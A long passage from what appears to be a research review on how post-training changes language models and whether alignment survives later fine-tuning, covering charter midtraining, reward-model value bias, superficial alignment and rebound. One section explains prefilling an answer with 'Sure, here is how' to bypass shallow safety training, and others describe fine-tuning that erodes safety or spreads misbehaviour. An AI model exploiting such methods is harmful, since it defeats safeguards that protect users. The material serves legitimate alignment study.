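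Baines and colleagues found something similar when they replaced fine-tuning on example assignments with GRPO. The reward covered only cases where the charter and profit agreed. Charter documents had raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT on such cases, but they raised it by only eight after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models then favored profit by a small majority whichever documents they had seen. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway, so the information from midtraining was still available but no longer determined its choice.

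### Why the studies disagree

Another experiment shows that even harmless data can erase the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The second model was trained on far fewer relevant tokens, so format wasn't the only difference between them. After 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the advantage was gone. The paper's list of contributions still describes the gains as surviving later fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

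| Study | Later training | Its relation to the documents | What remained of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | General SFT and DPO | Mostly unrelated | 25 points on two-option questions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | SFT, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Supportive | Gains on blackmail and similar tests |
| OpenAI | SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning | Unrelated | A small difference on two-option questions, little elsewhere |
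| Baines and colleagues | SFT with 2% of examples favouring profit | Contradictory | 8 points over the control |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5,000 instruction examples | Unrelated | No advantage |

Whether the documents' effects last depends partly on how later training relates to them. Anthropic's reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as its documents, so it did not work against their effects, whereas the 2% of contradictory examples directly opposed them. Training unrelated to the documents neither reinforces nor opposes them, and its results are mixed.

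Some of that remaining disagreement comes from how the studies measured behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* used two-option questions, most of which had thousands of matching documents in the training data. OpenAI found its clearest difference on the same questions, but the difference disappeared in chats and agent tasks. The two studies' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, since neither found a broad effect on realistic tasks after reasoning training, though only one tested for it.

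The documents also differed. OpenAI reused a set about unnamed or invented AIs in contrived situations. Anthropic's documents described Claude itself, gave reasons for its conduct, and had been improved over repeated rounds. Anthropic then continued training the model under the same name, which may have helped it apply the documents to its own behaviour. In the clerk experiments, by contrast, the fine-tuning answers gave an assignment without reasons, although adding phrases that mentioned the charter made little difference.

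The amount of later training explains less than one might expect about whether the effects of earlier training last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, half a billion tokens of aligned documents at the end of base-model training still had a strong effect after about 4 billion tokens of SFT. The animal-welfare documents, by contrast, lost their advantage after the model was trained on 5,000 short examples. That model had seen only 5 million tokens of documents, so its new values may never have been as well established. It was also trained through a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the weights that limits how much training can change, which may have had the same effect. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time in the same model.

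### Cognitive biases under swapped fine-tuning data

All of these studies planted something in the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, instead took existing base models and swapped their post-training to trace where cognitive biases come from. These are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. For example, a model with anchoring bias that is first asked whether to allocate more than 74% of a budget to some purpose then proposes a higher allocation than it would have otherwise.

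Two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, show different biases after fine-tuning. One is the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero for this bias. After each was fine-tuned on its own instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. These scores alone don't establish that the instruction data caused the bias, because the models also differed in pretraining.

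To check, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on the other's instruction data as well, with three random seeds for each combination. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models that shared a base had more similar scores than models that shared instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two common datasets showed the same pattern.

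Fine-tuning can therefore bring out a bias that the base model hardly displays, while the base model determines which bias comes out. Testing the base model alone would have missed this inheritance. The experiment doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text. The main runs also used low-rank adapters, which may exaggerate the base model's influence by limiting how far fine-tuning can move it. This is less of a concern because the Llama and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned. None of the comparisons isolated the effect of preference training.

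### Reward models that inherit a base model's leanings

Pretraining can also influence the result of RLHF through the reward model. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so its scores may reflect that model's pretraining as well as the human judgements it learned from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

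An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The new study found the same split more generally. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values.

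Christian and colleagues traced the split to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to these words before any instruction tuning. They also compared instruction-tuned models from the two families, using a score based on the difference in log-probabilities. In all 21 pairings, with models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher relative to "Love" on the Llama side. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and was surprisingly durable as they added preference data.

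A likely reason is that the chosen and rejected responses in ordinary preference data differ little in the values they express. If hardly any comparisons involve a choice between love and freedom, training provides little signal to change the reward model's initial ranking of the two.

The leaning could then grow during reinforcement learning. With $\beta = 0.05$, an inherited lead of 0.1 points multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 7.4 at the optimum, even though no judge ever preferred it. The effect in practice may be much smaller, because one-word answers are only indirect evidence about how a reward model scores whole paragraphs, where many other qualities affect the score. But the penalty for moving away from the starting model does not protect against this. If the policy and the reward model come from the same base model, they may share the leaning, and if they come from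 different ones, RLHF can give the policy a leaning that came from the reward model's base.

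## How much of the model post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model that continues forum posts into an assistant, but according to one influential hypothesis, it teaches the model very little. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the paper's word for post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, the base model could already write frank business advice, and post-training only taught it that the café prompt calls for advice rather than another forum post. If post-training only selects among behaviours the model already has, it may not remove the others.

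### The early evidence

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The model also tended to beat a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

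Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed how to decline a harmful request. They were enough to teach the model to refuse, but not reliably. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a post-trained model write answers, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the token that the post-trained model had chosen. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, averaged over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot". The base model usually ranked words that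 carried facts first.

The same paper then introduces URIAL, which uses a fixed prompt instead of post-training. The prompt contains general instructions and as few as three example answers in the style of a polite assistant. On the paper's own set of 1,000 instructions, base models given this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70B-Chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF.

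These results show that much of an assistant's behaviour was available before post-training, but not that the base model's original behaviours are still available afterwards.

### What agreement on tokens leaves out

At every position in the token comparison, the base model was given the post-trained model's answer up to that point. A base model will continue like an assistant after "Thank you for asking! The", but if given only the question, it may repeat the question or invent more. If the two models agreed on each token with probability 0.777, independently of the other tokens, the base model would reproduce the first 20 tokens of an answer 0.6% of the time.

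Counting first choices also misses changes in probability. If the probability of a flattering opening falls from 0.95 to 0.51, that opening is still the first choice, so the comparison shows no change, even though the model now flatters about half as often.

The base and post-trained models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the post-trained model's chosen token ranked on average within the base model's top five, and the KL divergence between the two models kept falling as the answer went on. Qi and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about safety training, which they found mainly affected the first few tokens of the answer.

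An invented case shows how much those few tokens can matter. A base model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 1% of the time, and the post-trained model does so 99% of the time. After the same opening, both models continue identically. The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is 4.5 nats, all of it from the opening, or about 0.02 nats per token when averaged over a 200-token answer. Post-training has made compliance much rarer in ordinary use, but a user who can supply the first words of the answer, "Sure, here is how", gets the base model's continuation every time.

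A model with shallow safety training can therefore pass a test on ordinary prompts while the residual probability of the old behaviour stays close to one when the answer opens differently. Lin and colleagues' figures don't establish that this happens, because they come from answers that the post-trained model generated on its own. The direct test is to start the trained model's answer with a compliant phrase and see whether it still refuses.

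### Rising scores with more examples

Critics objected that nobody had defined "superficial" or "knowledge", and that the early evidence came mostly from chat, where style counts for a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with checkable answers, fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly following a power law.

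They also trained Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, and the mathematics model scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time, though its preferences did follow accuracy on the multi-step questions. This result weakens the LIMA evidence, which rested on preference judgements, and shows how a reward model fitted to such judgements could favour an assistant's manner over correct arithmetic.

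Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type of error to separate style from reasoning. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The researchers conclude that post-training improves reasoning as well as style, and that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

The first finding is convincing, but the conclusion about where the ability came from is less so. A model may score higher after training on 7,500 examples because it has learned new mathematics, or because it uses methods it could already carry out more reliably. The dispute over sharpening involves the same ambiguity. The original hypothesis was too vague for anyone to tell which of these explanations would count against it.

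### Measuring superficiality in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a quantity. The complexity of a task is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that performs it to a given standard. They define it once for programs that must work alone and once for programs that can use a model's weights:

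$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}, \qquad C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, $P$ a program, and $P_\theta$ the same program with access to the weights $\theta$. Under the hypothesis, the first number is large for many useful tasks, and the second is small once $\theta$ is a pretrained model. The difference is the information the model contains about the task.

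No procedure can compute the shortest program, so the researchers build short ones and use the length of the shortest they find as an upper limit on the true minimum. A program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or the weights of a small adapter. These correspond to the different kinds of early evidence, so program length allows them to be compared on one scale. The model compresses any text in the program. A token to which it gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, so text the model already expects adds very little to the program's length. A token with probability 0.5 needs one bit, and a token with probability 0.001 needs about ten.

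On GSM8K, the pretrained models score between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brings the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about $5 \times 10^{11}$ bits, over 100 million times as much. A program of about 150 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long as the first, brings the score to 78.4%. Even the longest programs hardly improved on that.

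This defends the hypothesis against the objection about rising scores. Each target score has its own complexity, so a model can need a few hundred bytes for a good result and far more for an excellent one. But it doesn't support the claim that post-training teaches only format, because a program's length doesn't reveal its content, and 545 bytes can hold a hint about method as easily as a house style.

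The 2026 version sets no limit on how long a superficial program may be. Nobody has measured how long a program would have to be without the model, so it is unknown how much the model shortens the program. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K stopped rising only when programs reached about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, roughly the size of the model at 16 bits per weight. A program that long could contain a complete replacement model, so it is no evidence that the last gains were superficial.

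Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and in the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores little further. Post-training had apparently made good performance reachable with much shorter programs. Part of the effect may arise because the post-training data included GSM8K's training examples.

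The same measure could be applied to override, although the paper doesn't do so. Researchers would look for the shortest program that brings an old habit back in the trained model, so they could compare prompts and further fine-tuning by program length. As in the relapse test, it would be evidence that the habit survived if this program were much shorter than the one needed to produce the habit in a comparable model that never had it.

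### How many weights change

Another way to measure how much post-training changes a model is to compare its weights before and after. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* for published models trained with seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. These methods left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO changed fewer than 5% of the weights in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The changes were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

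The researchers then repeated two of the training runs, one of them with DPO, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. On average, the new models did at least as well as the originals, and over 90% of their weights were identical to the originals'. So training didn't need to update the other weights, although the researchers had to complete a full run to find out which ones it did need to update.

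The source of the training examples mattered more than the choice between SFT and preference training:

| Training | Examples close to what the model already writes | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | Yes | 91% |
| DPO after SFT on the same data | Yes | 81% |
| Ordinary SFT | No | 7% |
| DPO without that SFT | No | 7% to 8% |

The KL penalty had almost no effect on how many weights changed. GRPO left 69.8% unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. This is consistent with the small movement that Shenfeld and colleagues saw in on-policy training without a penalty.

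Later work has weakened the idea that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed threshold miscounts. Using a test that allows for the format, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than SFT did, but in some models it changed most of them.

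Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights receive a non-zero gradient at each training step, yet about 99% of the stored values stay the same because most changes are too small to survive rounding. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to be stored. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical step at their learning rate is about 0.000003, so the stored value changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, so a large share of unchanged weights mainly shows that the updates were small.

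The visible changes aren't randomly placed, however. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, about 58% of the weights that either of two runs changed were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that two runs' updates to the same layer are nearly orthogonal, so their directions are almost unrelated. Both findings can be true, since two runs may change the same weights in different directions. But *Sparsity Curse* also finds most of the updates in the middle layers, which conflicts with the even spread that Mukherjee and colleagues reported.

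None of these counts measures how much behaviour has changed. To cut flattery from 60% of answers to 1%, training has to lower its log-odds by about 5. Changing a million weights by 0.000005 each is enough to do that, if each weight multiplies a signal of 1 and all the effects add up. Each change would fall below Mukherjee and colleagues' threshold, so their method would count none of these weights as changed.

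For the same reason, unchanged weights are weak evidence that an old mechanism still works. A mechanism may keep all its weights but stop working because earlier layers no longer produce the signal that used to activate it.

### Changes in the network's activity

Researchers can directly compare activity in two versions of a model by giving both the same text. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their similarity score equals 1 when two layers represent a set of inputs in the same pattern. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, the weights also changed most in the final layers.

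The layers that change most were not the best ones to train, although the pattern of changes looks like support for the superficial view, since SFT mainly alters the layers that turn the model's internal state into words. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on GSM8K with small adapters on one inner fifth of its layers, compared with 28% with adapters on every layer. The smallest model scored 13.5% with adapters on only the last fifth of its layers, compared with 19% with adapters on all of them.

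Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions. On one of their benchmarks, the swaps moved a 13-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to show which layers matter. High average similarity on benchmark text suggests, but only weakly, that SFT keeps most of the base model's mechanisms. A rare behavior could still disappear without affecting the average.

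Lee and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO, a form of preference training, makes a model less toxic. They found that the mechanisms that produce toxic output remain in the network, but the trained model bypasses them. Toxic output therefore becomes rare in ordinary use, but training has not overridden the behaviour if the test is whether its mechanisms survive.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, found something comparable in a different task. They gave Llama-3-8B documents that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining, and the preferred behaviour was to answer from the document. They disabled the model's 32 attention layers (the parts that carry information between positions in the text) one at a time and measured how each affected the margin by which the model favoured the document's answer over the alternative. For 283 of 300 inputs, at least one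 layer clearly raised this margin and another clearly lowered it.

DPO raised the share of outputs containing the document's answer from 59% to 89%. It also changed the layers' effects considerably, and the average effect of eight layers reversed direction. On average, 11 layers still worked against the preferred answer, but the model had learned to outweigh their effect.

This is better evidence about mechanism than a count of weights, because the researchers intervened and observed the effect on the output. But it doesn't identify a habit that survived post-training. Silencing a layer removes everything the layer does, and a layer that lowers the score of the document's answer may be useful for other questions. The experiment also doesn't show whether the opposing layers would make the old behaviour return quickly under further training.

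Zhang and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour without altering its weights. They trained between 256 and 16,384 extra numbers that adjust the activity at a few places in the network while it runs. On a summarisation task with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a judge preferred the SFT model's summaries to human-written ones 44% of the time. DPO and the extra numbers each raised that to 62%.

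The controllers were less dependable elsewhere. One version for Llama-3-8B included the document's answer in 82% of its outputs but never gave that answer by itself, which the DPO model did 44% of the time. In the summarisation case, though, the controller changed behaviour as much as DPO did, and switching it off restores the SFT model exactly.

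## Whether trained behaviour reverts or becomes entrenched

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a post-trained model again for new tasks. This can weaken behaviour that post-training established, even when the new data is harmless. According to one theory, the model then drifts back towards what it learned in pretraining. A 2026 experiment suggests that some reinforcement learning makes good behaviour harder to dislodge.

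### Training as data compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use the term "elasticity" for the tendency to drift back. Their theory is based on the link between prediction and compression. Text that a model predicts well takes few bits to encode, so a lower next-token loss means that the training data can be encoded in fewer bits. A model trained on several datasets provides one code for all of them, so encoding one dataset in fewer bits can mean using more bits for the datasets that differ from it.

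The theorem considers a large dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$ (pretraining), a small one $\mathcal{D}_2$ (alignment) and a still smaller one $\mathcal{D}_3$ (later fine-tuning). In the combined data, the probability of a text is the average of its probabilities in the three sets, weighted by their sizes. As $\mathcal{D}_3$ grows, the model's compression of the other two changes at rates related by

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}$$

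Here $\gamma_i$ measures how well the model compresses dataset $i$, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion tokens of alignment data, $k$ is 10,000, so further training changes how well the model compresses the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much as it changes how well the model compresses the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring, which stands for the smaller dataset, stretches further.

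The proof assumes that each dataset's probability mass follows a Pareto distribution, a power law in which a few text openings carry far more probability than most. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their distributions have the same parameters. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory. It probably describes alignment data poorly, since a set of refusals that nearly all begin "I'm sorry" is much more concentrated than web text. Because all datasets have the same distribution in the theorem, only their sizes can make one more durable than another.

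The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets at once. In the example, alignment data would then make up about one token in 10,000 and have little influence on most text. Real SFT has a strong effect partly because it comes after pretraining, but the theorem does not account for training order.

The direction of the change is also a problem. The paper defines $\gamma_i$ as a constant minus the code length per token, so a larger value should mean better compression, but it then proves that both values rise and interprets the rise as a loss. The mathematics therefore supports the claim about relative size better than the claim that alignment deteriorates, which depends on the experiments.

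### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues define "resistance" as a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. They tested for it in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and in Llama 3 8B, using three SFT datasets. They split each dataset into thirds, saved the model after training on each third, and collected each saved model's answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier saved models on the answers of later ones, and vice versa.

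The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For the smaller Llama 2 model on Alpaca, training the third version on the first version's answers gave a loss of 0.167, compared with 0.235 in the other direction. Some differences were tiny, the smallest being 0.0002.

The consistency is striking, but the two directions use different target texts. If a model's answers become more varied during SFT, a later version's answers will be harder for any model to predict, so the forward loss will be higher even without any resistance. Every version in the experiment has also had some SFT, so the experiment doesn't test a return to the base model.

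"Rebound" is the claim that the more thoroughly a model has been aligned, the faster it reverts. In one test, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained to continue film reviews positively, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained on up to 2,000 negative reviews. A classifier measured the share of positive continuations. This share started higher in models with more positive training, but it fell faster before the decline slowed, and it ended lower than in the other models. A test with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern.

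A strongly positive model should fall quickly at first, because it gives the new examples a low probability and so each one produces a large update. That doesn't explain why it would end up below a model with less positive training. The spring analogy doesn't explain this either, at least on its own, because more alignment data should make the spring stiffer.

The effect was stronger in larger models across the Qwen range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The TinyLlama result fits the theory, since more pretraining raises $k$. But $k$ does not depend on model size, and larger models may simply learn more from each example, in either direction. In the review task, Ji and colleagues also found the effect in a 72-billion-parameter model, when they used DPO for the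 reversing stage, and when the negative reviews came first.

In all these tests, the second stage taught the opposite of the first, so even a model with no pull towards pretraining would have shifted away from the behaviour it learned first. Later training unrelated to that behaviour is a better test of reversion.

### Drift under harmless data

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and measured whether they moved back toward their pretrained versions. They compared the 20% of examples with the largest gradients with the 20% whose gradients were closest to the median. The table gives each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the pretrained model and from the aligned chat model it started as.

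| Model and examples | From the pretrained model | From the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Larger updates would take a model further from its aligned version, but would not by themselves bring it closer to the pretrained one. The movement towards the pretrained model is therefore better evidence of reversion than the rebound experiments. The models trained on the large-gradient examples also became less safe, and leaving those examples out preserved more of the safety training.

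However, the large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, where the chat model would have written at length, so part of the movement towards the pretrained model may be a return to shorter text. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights, and found modest correlations in the final layer and none in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary.

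### Why narrow training data rebounds faster

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of rebound, based on what a single SFT update does. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who studied coverage collapse.) Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as a safe one. In the simplest case, an answer is one token and training on one answer does not affect the scores of others. One update then changes $S$ by approximately

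$$\Delta S = \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,t_i}_{\text{driving force}} \;\underbrace{-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t_i$ is the share of answer $i$ in the training data. The model's aligned answers have relative frequencies $a_i$, which sum to one, and its other answers have relative frequencies $b_i$. The driving force depends on whether the training data looks more like the model's aligned answers or its other answers. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers.

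Suppose 90% of a model's answers are identically worded refusals, and the other 10% are spread evenly over 100 different answers. The rebound force is then $-0.9 + 0.001$, or about $-0.9$. If the refusals are instead spread evenly over ten wordings, $\sum a_i^2$ falls from 1 to 0.1 and the force is only about $-0.09$. When the new training data consists of answers the model has rarely given, the driving force is close to zero, so the model with one wording loses its refusals about ten times as fast as the model with ten.

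This happens because SFT raises the scores of the answers in its data and lowers every answer's score in proportion to its current probability. A single refusal with a probability of 0.9 has its score lowered ten times as much as each of ten refusals with a probability of 0.09, so refusals as a group lose less probability to other answers when they are spread over ten answers.

The formula for this force has no term for pretraining. In the simple case, the force is zero when the two groups balance, which happens at $S = 0.5$ if they are equally varied. The formula therefore explains why strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both unstable, but not why either should return to its pretrained rate in particular. The full version adds a matrix for how training on one text affects others, and this matrix could reflect what the network learned in pretraining.

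The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B base models after brief instruction training. When the second stage of training reversed the first, the models quickly returned to their baseline, however long the first stage had lasted. This was true of both safe behaviour and misbehaviour that had spread from training on harmful advice. A few steps of training on good advice largely removed that misbehaviour.

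To test the effect of narrow training, Huang and colleagues trained models to respond to the same harmful requests in one of four ways: with one fixed refusal, with ten stock refusals, with another model's safe answers, or with those answers rewritten in ten styles. They then continued training on either opposing data or general instructions. In both cases, models with narrower training lost safety faster when starting from the same level. The result with general instructions matters more, because that data doesn't teach the opposite behaviour.

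The richer answers are more varied than a stock refusal, but they may also explain why the request is dangerous, which could also make them last. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so they describe the results as consistent with the theory.

### Traces of earlier training

Their theory, unlike elasticity, also predicts that two models can learn alignment at different speeds even if they give aligned answers equally often, because they may differ in which aligned answers they give. Suppose two models both answer the café prompt frankly 40% of the time. In the first, 1% of the frank answers resemble a certain training set. The second was once trained on that set, and 20% of its frank answers resemble it. If both are now trained on the set, the driving force will be much larger in the second, so it should relearn frankness faster.

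Huang and colleagues tested whether trained behaviour becomes entrenched by training a behaviour, reversing it until its rate returned to the baseline, and then training it again. Models trained longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster, whether it was giving safe answers, writing positive or negative film reviews, or broader misbehaviour caused by training on harmful advice. A model whose misbehaviour rate has returned to normal can therefore still relearn the misbehaviour quickly.

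They also measured how much probability the reversed models still gave to the first-stage data. For safe answers, the base Gemma-2-2B model had an average log-probability per token of −1.38. In one set of runs, the reversed models averaged −1.15 when the first stage had lasted 128 steps and −1.04 when it had lasted 1,024, although the rate of safe answers had returned to the baseline in both cases.

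The comparison with the base model overstates the trace, because the reversed models had also trained on answers to similar prompts in the second stage. The gap between 128 and 1,024 first-stage steps is a fairer measure, and it was about 0.11 nats per token for safe answers but only about 0.02 for film reviews. The misbehaviour results were noisy. A pull towards pretraining would not by itself leave a trace that depends on the length of the first stage, but both could be present.

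### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI report behaviour that further training disturbed much less. They wrote synthetic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in 12 domains such as medicine, law and engineering. These conversations, in which the model was rewarded for showing the traits, made up 5% of a reinforcement learning run. The rest was the usual training mixture.

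The researchers compared the trait-trained model with one that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on the usual mixture alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built for other purposes, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the improvement disappeared on the ten evaluations they checked, so the gain came from the rewards.

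To test persistence, the team fine-tuned both the trait-trained model and the model from before reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, with higher scores meaning better behaviour.

| Evaluation | Fall without the RL | Fall after the RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
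| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, and reinforcement learning reduced that damage only slightly. Learning to give bad advice in one field can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Reinforcement learning did much more to prevent this spread, and the trait-trained model was largely protected from it.

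The comparison doesn't show that the traits provided the protection, because the model without the trait training also didn't receive the other 95% of the reinforcement learning run. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench good behaviour. Fine-tuning the model trained only on the usual mixture would distinguish between the two explanations.

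Scores with a ceiling are also hard to compare when the models start at different levels. The same change in log-odds that lowers a score from 0.80 to 0.45 would lower a score of 0.98 only to about 0.91. Some of the apparent protection could therefore come from a higher starting score.

The team did use the matched baseline when it tested resistance to prompts. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. Here the trait rewards do seem responsible for the resistance. But the Kyoto experiments on political opinions showed that resistance to a prompt doesn't guarantee resistance to training.

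### What could reconcile the findings

The results conflict less than "elastic" and "entrenched" imply, because the experiments measured different things. Ji and colleagues trained models in one behaviour and then in its opposite, and measured that behaviour. The closest equivalent in the OpenAI study is its two health scores, which fell by 0.31 and 0.21 even after reinforcement learning. Scores for conduct that the bad medical advice did not address fell least. Retraining can therefore change one behaviour easily while the rest of a model's conduct stays in place.

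Three differences in training might explain the protection that remains. One is the amount of training, but more training did not help in the smaller experiments. More positive examples led to a faster fall in Ji and colleagues' tests, and the models in Huang and colleagues' tests rebounded however long the first stage lasted. A large reinforcement learning run may be different. Huang and colleagues' theory assumes that training roughly preserves how examples influence one another, and they suggest that durable alignment probably requires changes too large for that assumption to hold.

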